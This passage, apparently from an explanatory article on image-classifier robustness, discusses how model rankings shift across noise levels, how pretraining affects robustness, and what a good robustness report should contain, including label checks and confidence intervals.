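Robustness to one kind of shift is also weak evidence of robustness to another. In the same testbed, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on artificially corrupted images and −0.05 with effective robustness on deliberately tampered images. A model that handles added fog or blur well may have no advantage on new, unaltered photographs.

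Rankings can change even when only the strength of a shift increases. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added ten levels of noise to pictures of handwritten digits. They trained networks on clean images and images with the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 other methods. The table shows some average accuracies for the three networks from each method that did best at level 4.

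| Network and training method | Noise level 4 | Noise level 5 | Noise level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-50, Spectral Decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |
| Small network, CAD | 94.1% | 78.7% | 58.6% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |

At level 4, the two ResNet-50 methods are almost tied, but at level 6 they are more than 20 points apart. Among the small networks, CAD is slightly ahead of Mixup at level 4 and well behind at levels 5 and 6. Choosing the networks that did best at level 4 exaggerates the later drops a little, because some of them were probably lucky there. Handwritten digits are also much simpler than photographs. Still, *CNS-Bench* found a similar change in ranking on generated photographs, so a test at one strength may not identify the better model at another.

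Pretraining doesn't remove this problem. Li and colleagues found that CLIP models could learn a new task almost perfectly and still lose much of their accuracy under a mild shift of a kind rare in their pretraining data. In some cases they lost more than models trained from scratch. Good results on familiar ImageNet shifts therefore don't guarantee robustness in a specialised use.

### What a good report contains

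A reader can judge a robustness claim much more easily if the report includes the following:

- Accuracy and number of images for each difficulty group, on both test sets. These figures let readers split the drop themselves. The difficulty scores should come from people or from models outside the comparison, because selecting images by a tested model's errors puts that model at a disadvantage.
- Accuracy with both the original and the corrected labels. Wrong labels collect among the hardest images, and a model may gain on the original labels by learning the annotators' habits. Reviewers should also check a random sample of apparently correct answers, since reviewing only apparent mistakes can hardly lower a score.
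- A search for subsets on which more accurate models do worse, with a method such as OODSelect. An upward trend over the whole test set can hide such groups. Separate models should choose the subset and measure the result, and the report should give the loss in accuracy as well as the correlation.
- Models from different training sources, with a separate trend for each source. Otherwise, a model may look robust only because its training data resembled the shifted images. The report should also say whether any test images appeared in the training data.
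- OOD accuracy alongside effective robustness, at several strengths of shift where possible. A model can be far above its trend and still be a poor choice, and its lead may disappear when the shift becomes slightly stronger.
- Confidence intervals for each group and for each difference between models. At 70% accuracy, 10,000 images give a 95% margin of about 0.9 points, but a hard group of 500 images with 50% accuracy has a margin of about 4.4 points.

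A confidence interval for the difference between two models should account for the errors they share. Suppose one model beats another by two points on 1,000 images. If there are only 60 images that just one model gets right, 40 for the better model and 20 for the other, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.5 points and the lead is fairly clear. If there are 300 such images, split 160 to 140, the margin is about 3.4 points and the same lead could easily be due to chance.
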